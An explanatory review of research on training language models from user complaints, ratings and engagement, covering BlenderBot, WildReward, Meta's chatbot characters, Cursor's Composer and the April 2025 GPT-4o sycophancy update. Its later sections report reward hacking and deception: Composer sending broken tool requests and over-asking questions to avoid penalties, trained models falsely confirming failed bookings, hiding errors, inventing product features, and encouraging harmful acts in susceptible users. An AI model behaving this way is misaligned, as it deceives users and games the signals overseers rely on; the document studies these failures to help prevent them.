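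The team ran three rounds of this training on the full-sized model, BlenderBot 3x. Crowdworkers rated 94.4% of its replies as good, up from 85.3%. They had also provided many of the reward model's labels, so their ratings partly measure how well the model learned their taste. Users of the public site liked 3.47% of the new model's replies and disliked 1.40%, compared with 2.12% and 1.63% for the old model. This test covered 957 conversations. If they were split equally between the two models and were of the usual length, dislikes fell from about 95 to 81, which could easily be chance, while likes rose from about 120 to 200.

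The reward model did not make the smaller chatbot safer. In the most hostile conversations, its share of safe replies fell from 64.2% to 59.8%. Penalising unsafe replies didn't solve this, because the chatbot had no examples of what to write instead and often became incoherent. The team got the share above 99% by adding examples in which the chatbot suggests a change of subject. They labelled these replies good in unsafe conversations and bad in safe ones, so that the chatbot wouldn't change the subject all the time.

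### Rewarding replies, length and mood

In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used 3.1 million BlenderBot replies but not users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They trained a classifier to predict, from the conversation so far, what the user would do next. The chatbot then wrote 20 candidate replies each time and sent the one with the highest predicted score.

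Crowdworkers compared these replies with the original chatbot's. The lead in the table is the percentage of comparisons the new replies won minus the percentage they lost. GPT-3.5 checked the replies for unwanted behaviour, and the researchers agreed with more than 90% of its answers.

| Signal that the classifier predicted | Lead | Asks for information | Off topic | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
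| None (original chatbot) | – | 32.5% | 11.5% | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| User replied | −1.0 | 47.5% | 16.0% | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| Reply of 20 or more words | +12.0 | 46.0% | 15.0% | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| Reply of 5 or more words | +5.0 | 56.0% | 13.0% | 19.0% | 9.5% |
| Same, and not negative | +8.5 | 60.0% | 14.5% | 13.0% | 6.0% |
| Same, and positive | +6.5 | 41.0% | 11.0% | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| Same, and joyful | +9.5 | 49.0% | 12.0% | 8.5% | 6.0% |

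Only the leads for long replies and joyful replies were significant at the usual 5% level. Choosing the candidate to which the chatbot assigned the highest probability gave a lead of 3.0, so part of each lead may have come from having 20 candidates to choose from.

The signal "user replied" counts every user who leaves as a complaint. Training on it produced no improvement and the most controversial replies, and Pang and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have provoked users into answering once more. An earlier chatbot experiment had lengthened conversations by rewarding the chatbot when they continued. These results suggest that a chatbot could earn such a reward by provoking users, even if they didn't like its replies.

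Rewarding joy halved the share of controversial replies, but a chatbot that steers towards cheerful answers may avoid talking about an injustice or a bad day. Pang and colleagues also tried to predict angry or disgusted reactions, the closest of their signals to a complaint. Their classifier was right only about 55% of the time, so they gave up on it.

### Reading complaints from the next message

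Users send a follow-up message far more often than they click a rating button. In the Google study, Nam and colleagues found that about 2% of conversations had a thumbs rating and about 67% had a later message that a classifier could label. The remaining third ended after one exchange.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether such messages could improve a model. They collected 20,000 conversations in which a user seemed dissatisfied and had GPT-4o-mini write new answers, either from scratch or using the user's complaint. They trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate these answers. As a control, they did the same with 20,000 random conversations. GPT-4 graded the trained models' answers to the 80 short questions in MT-Bench and to 500 longer, more detailed questions from WildBench. The table shows the results for the WildChat logs.

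| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| KTO on praised and criticised answers | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers, random conversations | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers, dissatisfied users | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers that use the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

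Most of the improvement came from imitating a stronger model. Choosing conversations with dissatisfied users instead of random ones helped Vicuna on MT-Bench but not Mistral, and helped neither on WildBench. The comparison was weak, though, because the automatic detector often mistook other messages for feedback, and the random conversations must have included many dissatisfied users.

Training on answers that used the complaint raised scores on the short questions and lowered them on the long ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that these answers teach a model to guess at unstated wishes, which is unhelpful when the prompt already states what the user wants.

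Praise was also risky to train on. In logs from LMSYS, a site where people compare chatbots, the prompts that led to praise were lower quality than average. Many came from users who were trying to get around a model's safety training and praised it to encourage more harmful answers. Refusals made up less than 3% of answers whether users reacted well, badly or not at all.

### WildReward's reward model

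*WildReward* uses the same WildChat logs, but trains a reward model instead of copying new answers. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 82% expressed no clear opinion of the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% positive. The language model gpt-oss-120b sorted follow-ups into five levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. It defaulted to the neutral middle level without strong evidence, and the researchers discarded those cases at the end.

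The last answer in a conversation has no follow-up, so the data never show how users felt when they left.

To find more positive examples, the team counted relevant follow-up questions as mild approval. They also relabelled about 12,000 neutral cases as positive because the user had expressed approval within two turns on a similar topic. The relabelling seemed right in 18 of the 20 cases checked.

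The reward model predicts the probability that an answer's level y exceeds each of the three thresholds between the four remaining levels. Its score is

r(x) = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3),

which is the expected level, from 1 to 4. This gives the score an absolute meaning that the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't provide. The model was better than conventional reward models at predicting whether real users would react well to an answer, when the answers came from different conversations.

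The reward model's results on standard tests were mixed. The version with 8 billion parameters scored 86.0% on RewardBench, below seven of the eight conventional reward models in the comparison. But it came first on a test where the worse answer often has the more attractive style, scoring 69.7% against 62.8% for the next best model. With the same amount of data, a reward model trained on feedback from ten times as many users did better.

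A small share of wrong labels had a large effect. The team found 572 cases, about 0.3% of the data, where a user had objected to a correct refusal, and changed the labels. This raised how often a smaller version of the reward model preferred the refusal to a harmful request from 28.5% to 90.4%. But on harmless requests, the reward model's accuracy in preferring the helpful answer fell from 97.0% to 72.0%.

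The team used the reward model to train Llama-3.1-8B with DPO. In the offline version, the original model wrote all the answers in advance. In the online version, the model being trained wrote new answers throughout training. ArmoRM is a conventional reward model. The average covers six tests.

| Training | GSM8K (mathematics) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6 | 33.1 | 55.7 | 58.1 |
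| Offline, WildReward | 84.3 | 33.8 | 55.4 | 58.6 |
| Online, ArmoRM | 86.7 | 37.9 | 57.7 | 60.4 |
| Online, WildReward | 87.9 | 41.3 | 63.5 | 62.6 |

This is the strongest evidence so far that complaints and praise in ordinary conversations can train a useful reward model. But it's unclear how much the users contributed, because the sorting model, gpt-oss-120b, was much larger than the reward model and may have added its own judgment of the answers. Comparing this reward model with a second one, trained on gpt-oss-120b's ratings of the same answers without the follow-ups, would show how much the users' reactions added.

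### Why the results conflict

In one WildChat study, Liu and colleagues trained models on a fixed set of answers. In the other, WildReward got its best results by scoring the policy's own new answers. WildReward's offline version used the same reward model but gained almost nothing. Similarly, users' thumb ratings improved BlenderBot only after a reward model had generalised from them, and a second round on the new model's replies helped further. DRIFT, Wang and colleagues' method for learning from dissatisfied users, also draws new answers from the current policy in every round.

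The grading may also have hidden some of the benefit. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) inserted errors into good answers to 500 difficult questions. In one example, they removed the condition from a command to delete inactive accounts, so that it deleted every account. Two models tried to improve the faulty answers, with and without a simulated complaint. The team repeated the test with 1,000 real complaints. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint.

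| Errors and model | Fixed without the complaint | Fixed with it | Judge chose the fixed answer when only the complaint led to a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Inserted, Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| Real, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |

Complaints helped both models fix errors, but the judge often preferred an answer that still had the error. Judges did worst on errors that a strong model couldn't find unaided, where a complaint is most valuable. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions, it was right 87.7% of the time on errors it could fix by itself and 72.2% of the time on those it could fix only with the complaint.

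The figures for real complaints are less certain than those for inserted errors. Another language model judged whether each revision had fixed the problem, and for real complaints its verdicts agreed with a human's only slightly better than chance. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also didn't train any models. Liu and colleagues' reward model scored answers written from scratch higher even when it was given the complaint, though by a much smaller margin, so hiding the complaint from it can't explain all of their findings.

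Many complaints should not change a model's general behaviour. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model to sort real feedback, it classified only 47.9% as applying to everyone who might ask the same question. For example, if someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, that feedback is useful for answering them but doesn't apply to everyone who wants a pasta recipe.

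### When the gains decay

Most of these studies trained for no more than a few rounds. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) trained small models every night for up to a year on the attempts that seemed to have gone well. The users were simulated, so the experiments show how errors can build up but not how often real users would cause them.

Most of the 127 runs used Qwen3-0.6B as an assistant in a simulated online shop. It handled 30 requests a day and took a daily exam scored from 0 to 100. When Kongsilp selected the training examples by their true outcome, the score rose from 13 to about 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own attempts with the help of the user's comments, the score peaked at about 52 and was 5 at the end of the year.

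Kongsilp then tried a separate model that read only the user's request and reaction, and never changed during a run. One version counted polite failures as successes, such as when a shopper who had received nothing thanked the assistant warmly for trying and left. Three of the five runs collapsed after the first night.

The next version first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result. It ignored silence, thanks for the effort, and users who moved on. It misread polite complaints and users giving up as success 1.0% of the time, down from 15.8%. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, close to the scores of runs that used true outcomes.

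By day 60, those four runs had fallen to between 9 and 22, although at most 10% of their training examples were failures. The strict reader had accepted only about two examples a day, compared with about 20 when Kongsilp used true outcomes. Having so few examples may explain the decline, but earlier runs with even fewer had kept their gains for two weeks. Kongsilp hasn't yet tested this explanation by training on two true successes a day.

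Early mistakes did the most damage. Across the three versions of the reader, seven of the 20 runs learned from a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those ended with scores of 3 or less. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and it had never accepted an example. The effect may be smaller for subtler skills, because the shopping assistant mainly learned to complete a purchase. When trained on true outcomes, it went from buying something in 19% of exam tasks to buying something in 99%, but it didn't choose better products.

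Customer service was harder, because the simulated customers couldn't see whether the assistant had changed their booking correctly. The reader interpreted their thanks correctly, yet 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. After training on customers' reactions, a model with 1.7 billion parameters fell from 23% to 4% success on the exam. Training on true outcomes also lowered its success, to 13%, so the customers' thanks can't account for the whole decline. The difference between the two kinds of training was clearest on airline tasks, where the model reached 35% with true outcomes and 2% with customers' reactions.

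### Meta's CharacterFlywheel

The largest test involved Meta's chatbot characters. Nie and colleagues describe 15 versions of the underlying model, eight of which came after the public launch in July 2024. For each of these, Meta gave the new model to a random group of users for seven days and compared them with users of the current model.

Meta measured the breadth and depth of engagement. Breadth is the average share of days on which a user engaged with the characters, and depth is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at all. Seven of the eight versions improved engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

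The team trained classifiers to predict five user signals: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, a love emoji, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback. They kept only continuing the conversation and the thumbs-up, which gave the most consistent results. This meant dropping the thumbs-down and written feedback, the two signals closest to a complaint.

For each prompt taken from user traffic, a model wrote several candidate replies, and the two classifiers helped reward models rank them. The highest-ranked reply became a training example if its score was high enough. Reinforcement learning instead used the reward model trained on annotators' comparisons.

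Nie and colleagues don't report a comparison of training with and without the two classifiers, so it's unclear how much users' reactions contributed to the gains. There is much better evidence that users' prompts helped. Training on prompts from the latest model's traffic, instead of older traffic, raised depth by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6%. Other changes contributed to the gains, including image generation, which raised breadth by 1.7% when Meta introduced it.

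### Four biases in the user signals

Nie and colleagues found that classifiers predicting whether users would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up largely matched the annotator-based reward model on which versions were better. They still considered user signals unsuitable as a direct reward, for four reasons.

Users often gave a thumbs-up to a concrete answer but not to the clarifying question that came before it. The classifier learned to prefer long answers over clarifying questions, even when the question had made the good answer possible.

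Users tended to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the character was thanking them or wishing them a good night, so the classifier learned to reward flattery. Nie and colleagues compare this to the sycophancy OpenAI found in ChatGPT, which became notorious with an update to GPT-4o.

The ratio of positive to negative reactions differed greatly between romantic role-play and image generation, so a classifier could predict many reactions by recognising the task, without judging the reply.

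A user who was already pleased was more likely to react well to the next reply. The classifier gave too much weight to the mood of the earlier conversation and too little to the reply it was supposed to score.

The last two biases should matter less when a developer compares candidate replies to the same prompt, because the candidates share the same task and earlier turns. They matter again when the developer sets one minimum score for all prompts, since replies in cheerful conversations or popular tasks will pass more easily. Comparing candidates doesn't reduce the first two biases, because candidates can still differ in whether they ask a question or answer at length, and in whether they flatter the user.

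### Version 12

Meta's twelfth version looked unusually good before release. On prompts from user traffic, the reward model rated its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time. For successful versions, that figure was usually between 50% and 65%. But in the live test, breadth rose by only 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%.

On prompts from internal testers, the reward model had scored the new version higher only 43.7% of the time, which was a warning sign. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the model towards replies that the reward model could not score reliably. The share of replies with emojis had also jumped in versions 11 and 12.

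These win rates came from reward models trained on annotators' comparisons, which are collected more carefully than users' thumbs. Even this signal failed under strong optimisation in version 12, and Nie and colleagues give that as a further reason to keep the noisier user signals out of reinforcement learning. Version 12 doesn't show what would happen if thumbs were the reward. Meta now aims for a win rate of about 60% and treats anything above 65% as a danger sign. Engagement rose again in the next three versions, but that is too few to show that 65% is the right limit.

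Correcting the reward model may not be enough to remove an unwanted behavior. In a separate experiment, the team deleted all emojis from the reward model's input, so it could no longer reward them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The policy was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation, so the team also had to clean up the training prompts.

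### Is engagement the right goal?

Meta's results show that people used the characters more, but not whether they were better off. Someone may come back every day because they enjoy the conversation, because they are lonely and it helps, or because they find it hard to stop. Breadth and depth of engagement would rise in all three cases. When Pang and colleagues rewarded their chatbot for getting a reply, it became more controversial, which could count as progress if engagement were the only measure.

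Meta also tracked other qualities. The share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. Unnecessary refusals in user traffic fell from over 20% to under 5% by version 15. Some abilities got worse. Version 7 scored 50.5% on a test of difficult mathematics, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model it came from, though this may matter little to someone chatting with a fictional character. Neither these measures nor any seven-day test can show whether months of talking to the characters were good for users.

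## How can a model reduce complaints without serving users better?

A policy that learns from complaints can raise its reward by giving answers whose faults people overlook, forgive or don't bother to report. The complaint log then looks the same as it would if the answers had improved. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found two such shortcuts in a live product, and researchers have produced more extreme ones with simulated users.

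### Two ways to lower the complaint rate

If a reward subtracts one point for every complaint and only dissatisfied users complain, the average reward is −d × a, where d is the dissatisfaction rate and a is the probability that a dissatisfied user complains. Halving a therefore raises the average reward as much as halving d, even though it leaves just as many users dissatisfied.

Lowering a by one percentage point usually prevents more complaints than lowering d by one point, although a has less room to fall. With d = 0.3 and a = 0.05, a one-point drop in d prevents 0.5 complaints per 1,000 responses, while a one-point drop in a prevents 3. A model may also lack the knowledge or skill to fix its errors but still be able to lower a by changing its wording. For example, it can present a guess with confidence, mention a limitation where few people will read it, or praise the user's plan so warmly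 that objecting feels rude.

A user who never notices an error counts as satisfied, so completely hiding an error lowers d instead of a. In the next example, d is instead the share of responses with a serious error, so that hidden errors still count, and a is the probability that the user notices the error and reports it.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with a serious error, d | 30% | 60% |
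| Errors that users notice and report, a | 20% | 5% |
| Complaint rate | 6% | 3% |
| Estimate of d with the old propensity | 30% | 15% |

The model used to make 300 errors and draw 60 complaints per 1,000 responses. Now it makes 600 errors and draws 30 complaints. Its reward has gone up because complaints halved, even though errors doubled.

### Why old propensities mislead

Inverse propensity weighting doesn't help here if the developer measured the propensity before training. Dividing the new complaint rate by the old propensity gives 0.03/0.2 = 0.15, so the developer would conclude that training had halved the error rate. The propensity is now 0.05, so the actual error rate is 0.03/0.05 = 0.6.

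Training can lower users' average propensity to report errors by changing the mix of errors, even if users respond to each kind as before. Suppose they report 25% of glaring errors and 5% of subtle ones. If three quarters of the old model's errors were glaring and the rest were subtle, the average propensity was 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.2. If all the new model's errors are subtle, the average is 0.05.

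The policy with fewer complaints will look better whatever fixed propensity the developer chooses for a group of responses, because weighting divides both policies' complaint rates by the same number. In the search simulation by Ai and colleagues, using old propensities did harm after users changed their habits. A policy that learns from complaints can make the propensities out of date just by improving its score.

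A propensity model that takes the response as input could in principle distinguish subtle errors from glaring ones. But it is fitted to the old policy's responses, and training then moves the policy towards whatever the reward model overrates. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (not Lambert's textbook of the same title) compares this to feedback loops in other data analysis, where decisions based on old data change the data that come next. A good fit to past feedback therefore doesn't guarantee a good reward for training.

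### Cursor's Composer

Cursor's coding agent, Composer, reads files, runs commands and edits code. In the company's own account, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how they train it on the reactions of the people who use it. In each cycle, Cursor

1. collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version,
2. converts the users' reactions into rewards,
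3. adjusts the model's weights, and
4. runs a set of tests, then releases the new version if they show no significant decline.

A cycle takes about five hours, which lets Cursor release several versions a day, so nearly all the training data come from the version it is training. Jackson and colleagues report that the rewards are still noisy, and they expect older data would make it easier to train a behaviour past the point where it helps.

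In a live comparison for Composer 1.5, edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't give the underlying rates or the number of users. Fewer dissatisfied follow-ups could mean a lower d or a lower a. The rise in lasting edits makes a real improvement more likely, because merely discouraging complaints wouldn't obviously lead users to keep more of the model's code. But users also keep code with bugs they haven't noticed, so a shift towards subtler bugs could improve both measures.

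When Composer tried to use a tool, such as a command for reading a file, it sometimes wrote an invalid request. Cursor originally discarded these cases from the training data, so they could never bring a negative reward. Composer then learned to send invalid requests on tasks where it was likely to fail.

Suppose a success scores +1 and a failure −1. A task with a 20% chance of success then scores −0.6 on average, while a broken request always scores 0. Training makes recorded failures less likely but doesn't penalize broken requests, so the share of broken requests grows. In terms of complaints, the policy had found responses with a complaint propensity of zero. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken requests as negative examples.

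More subtly, Composer learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and code it didn't write couldn't count against it. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never penalized asking too often. The share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply if the team hadn't noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

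The thumbs-up classifiers that Nie and colleagues tested at Meta were biased the opposite way, against clarifying questions. Neither company's reward measured whether a request needed clarifying.

### Do real users expose such tricks?

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more of a risk but also easier to catch. In a simulated environment, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users are less forgiving because they are trying to get work done. If the reward captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition, and each attempt to cheat reveals a flaw in the training system.

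Meta's version 12 scored very well on the reward model, but a live test revealed the problem within a week. Users of a coding tool can also run the code, so they find many faults that a reader of medical or legal advice would miss.

But the argument holds only if the reward captures what users want, and a complaint count doesn't do that when the policy can change how often users complain. In the example above, users would file half as many bug reports about a model that makes twice as many errors. Cursor's own cases also give the argument limited support. The team caught the clarifying questions by watching the share of responses with edits, which measures the model's behavior and doesn't depend on complaints.

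Updating every five hours keeps the responses in the training data current, but it doesn't separate d from a. It also gives the policy more chances to find a gap before anyone looks at the trend.

Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to change as agents take on longer tasks. Users may return only every few hours, and will then judge a complete result. This should make each reaction more informative about whether the task succeeded, but users will see a smaller part of what the agent did.

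### Experiments with simulated users

The best-known demonstration of how far such training can go is *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues), which dates from 2024 and used small models. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through safety training. They let it talk to simulated users, labelled the best-rated conversations good and the worst-rated bad, trained it on those labels with KTO, and repeated the process with the new model.

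| Setting | What simulated users rated highly | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful desire, such as using drugs | Encourage the user to act on it |
| Booking a trip | Hearing that the booking had succeeded | Report success after the booking had failed |
| Advice about trying something harmful | The rest of the conversation, if they had tried it and enjoyed it | Leave out the drawbacks |
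| Political questions | Agreement with their views | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The researchers found similar results with Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

The booking setting is closest to the problem of hidden errors. The model's booking tool always returned an error, which the user couldn't see. Users tended to react badly when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to say the booking had gone through. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip, such as by mentioning the weather at the destination, or kept asking for details as if there had been no error. A real traveller would discover the lie at the airport, long after giving the rating.

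In the therapy setting, the simulated users wanted encouragement and were pleased to get it, so d, as they judged it, really was low. The model hid nothing from them, and even a perfect estimate of d would have rewarded these answers.

Few real people would respond like this, so Williams and colleagues also tested a mixed population in which only 2% of users gave such ratings. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and behaved properly with the rest. It distinguished them by the background information in the prompt, which described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The result also held when the prompt didn't describe them as gullible.

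A small minority is enough because the policy can respond differently to different people. If g is the average reward from susceptible users and n is the average from everyone else, the total is

0.02 × g + 0.98 × n.

A policy that can distinguish the groups can raise g without lowering n, whereas one that can't has to trade g against n and ends up favoring the majority. The change would be hard to see in the overall complaint rate, which would fall by only 0.2 percentage points even if the rate among susceptible users fell from 10% to zero.

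A model has less opportunity for such targeting with paid annotators, because it usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. When users give the feedback, the model has their conversation to draw on, and sometimes a memory of earlier ones.

### Why the safeguards partly failed

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety data into every round of training. Even when this made up 75% of the data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. It did improve the model's scores on standard tests of toxic language and of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. A developer who relied on those tests would have thought the safety data had worked.

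The tests were generally poor detectors, since training on user feedback often left the scores unchanged. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original, presumably because nothing in the test questions resembled those users.

The team also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, veto harmful conversations before they became training data. They tried giving it a general instruction, a list of principles, or a five-point scale of harm, and also tried using the vetoed conversations as bad examples. Vetoes often helped, but none of these versions was clearly the best. In the booking setting, vetoes stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the trained model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which the judge was less likely to notice.

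The vetoes failed for different reasons in different settings. In the booking and advice settings, the judge missed much of the harmful behaviour. In the therapy and political settings, the judge removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned from borderline cases that the judge had passed.

These experiments show what training on bad feedback can produce, but not how often real users give such feedback. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the setting in which users tried something harmful and enjoyed it was unrealistic. Language models played all the users, and current models are much more capable than the ones in these tests. Greater ability could help a model recognise that it shouldn't lie about a booking, but would also help it recognise a susceptible user.

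### Evaluators who cannot see everything

The false booking confirmations worked because the user saw only the conversation. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses the general effects of training when evaluators see only part of what happened. In the paper's model, the evaluator forms a belief about the rest and gives a rating based on that belief.

Let J be the average true value of what a policy does, and J_obs its average value as it appears to the evaluator. Sometimes the evaluator overestimates the value and sometimes underestimates it. If E⁺ is the average overestimate and E⁻ the average underestimate, then

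J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻.

Training with unlimited comparisons selects the policy with the highest J_obs. If that policy doesn't also have the highest J, it has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the policy that does, so its E⁺ must be higher, its E⁻ must be lower, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation, because the policy looks better than it is. They call the second overjustification, because the policy gives up real value to make a good impression. Their proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the evaluator.

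One example is an agent that installs software and can suppress error messages. Suppose a visible failure is worth −1 to the user, a hidden failure is worth −2 because it is harder to repair, and leaving the system untouched is worth 0. If the log is empty, the user can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. A user who thinks a hidden failure has probability p will value an empty log at −2p. Hiding the error therefore looks better to the user than showing it whenever p is below 0.5, although it is always worse for them.

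An empty error log resembles a response that gives the user no reason to complain. Users who assume that an empty log means nothing went wrong reward the agent for hiding errors. But a successful installation normally leaves no message either, so a sceptical user assumes the agent skipped it. The agent then learns to print a long log that the user would rather not see. A chat assistant could similarly avoid complaints by filling its answers with evidence of effort.

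Lang and colleagues also asked whether a developer could correct for this by modelling what the evaluator sees and believes. In four small simulated cases, standard training never found the best policy, while training with the correct model of the evaluator found it in three. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the feedback did not determine the answer. In the software example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent has switched off error messages, so feedback can reveal only the average value of those two events, however much the developer collects. A complaint log cannot separate d and a for the same reason.

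A worse policy can look best only if the evaluation error shifts in its favour by at least as much as its true value falls (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*). In the earlier example, the true error rate rose by 30 percentage points while the weighted estimate fell by 15, so the evaluation error shifted by 45 points.

### Ratings given before the outcome is known

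Even a user who sees everything the model did may not yet know how its advice will turn out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this with shopping assistants in *RLHS*. The assistant could see the features of three products, and a simulated customer had to rely on what the assistant said. A customer who bought nothing got a utility of 0, and one whose purchase lacked a required feature got −1. Otherwise, the utility was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so buying that product at that price scored 1.

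When simulated customers rated the assistant immediately after the conversation, training steadily raised their satisfaction while their true utility fell below zero. In one case, the customer wanted an 8K screen, and the trained assistant claimed that two of the three products had one, when none did. The same pattern appeared with restaurant recommendations and course advice.

Liang and colleagues then showed the evaluator a simulated outcome, such as whether the purchase had the right screen, before asking for the rating. Satisfaction and true utility now rose together. The simulated outcome didn't have to be perfect, because the assistant's claims didn't influence it. An assistant trained this way was also more truthful on a general test of factual questions, while the one trained on immediate ratings became less truthful than before training.

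Complaint logs mostly record immediate reactions. A user who discovers a week later that the model's advice was wrong may never return to the conversation to press thumbs-down. The log then shows no complaint, or even a thumbs-up, for the wrong answer.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case from a large public service is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of 27 April to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

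OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. The update also included changes to the use of memory and more recent data, among others. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but no test required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and it now says this was the wrong decision.

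OpenAI's "early assessment" of the cause was that each change had looked beneficial by itself but may have contributed to the problem in combination. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so the new reward "likely" amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

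The case therefore doesn't prove that thumbs ratings caused the problem. To find out, OpenAI would have to train the same update without the new reward, and it reports no such comparison. The account does establish that OpenAI used users' ratings as a training reward, released a markedly sycophantic model, and saw favourable user ratings during the process.

Those favourable ratings were weak evidence, because the trial relied on the same kind of signal as the training. OpenAI's small trials measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model. If users reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will flatter them, and they will rate it highly in the trial. The expert testers' unease was more informative because it came from a different source.

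OpenAI also says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Even if this is true of nearly every thumbs-down, a drop in their number is weak evidence of better quality, because flattery may make people less inclined to object while leaving the errors in place.

### Do users rate flattering or harmful answers well?

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) used three experiments with 2,405 participants to measure how people rate sycophantic answers. Some participants imagined themselves in a conflict where most people would have considered them in the wrong. Others discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers randomly varied whether the AI endorsed what the participant had done.

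After talking to the endorsing chatbot about a real conflict, people felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. In both experiments covered by the paper's 2025 preprint, participants rated the quality of sycophantic answers about 9% higher. A reward model trained on these ratings would therefore give higher scores to answers that left people less willing to repair their relationships.

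The preference may level off. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) created four versions of GPT-5.4-mini by giving it different instructions. Each of 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one version. In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer to a factual question. The accuracy figures below show how often each version still gave the right answer at the end.

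| Version | Accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy before agreement | 81.9% |
| No special instructions | 59.6% |
| Told to be supportive | 44.7% |
| Told to agree even at the expense of accuracy | 8.7% |

Participants gave the most accurate version the lowest ratings. Its average satisfaction rating was 3.76 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.41 for the version without special instructions. People also found it less respectful, although it was instructed to be respectful. But the two sycophantic versions didn't score significantly higher than the version without special instructions, which already agreed with users most of the time.

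These results suggest that training on ratings would penalise a model for becoming more independent than today's typical assistant, but might not reward it for becoming much more flattering. Naveed and Fain caution that their instructions changed the tone as well as the amount of agreement, so people may have disliked the accurate version's tone rather than its disagreement. They also measured accuracy and satisfaction on different tasks, so the study doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers. In a second study, 198 people used the same versions to get feedback on emails they had written, and the quality of the final emails didn't differ significantly between versions.

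The largest study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), had a language model classify more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It looked for conversations that could distort the user's beliefs, those in which the user handed moral judgements to the AI, and those in which the user handed it important personal decisions. All three kinds had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

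The ratings differed when there were signs that harm had actually occurred. Conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs still had an above-average share of thumbs-up. Those in which users had acted against their own values, such as by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it, had a share well below average. Users gave bad ratings to harm they recognised, but someone who believes something false doesn't know there is anything to complain about.

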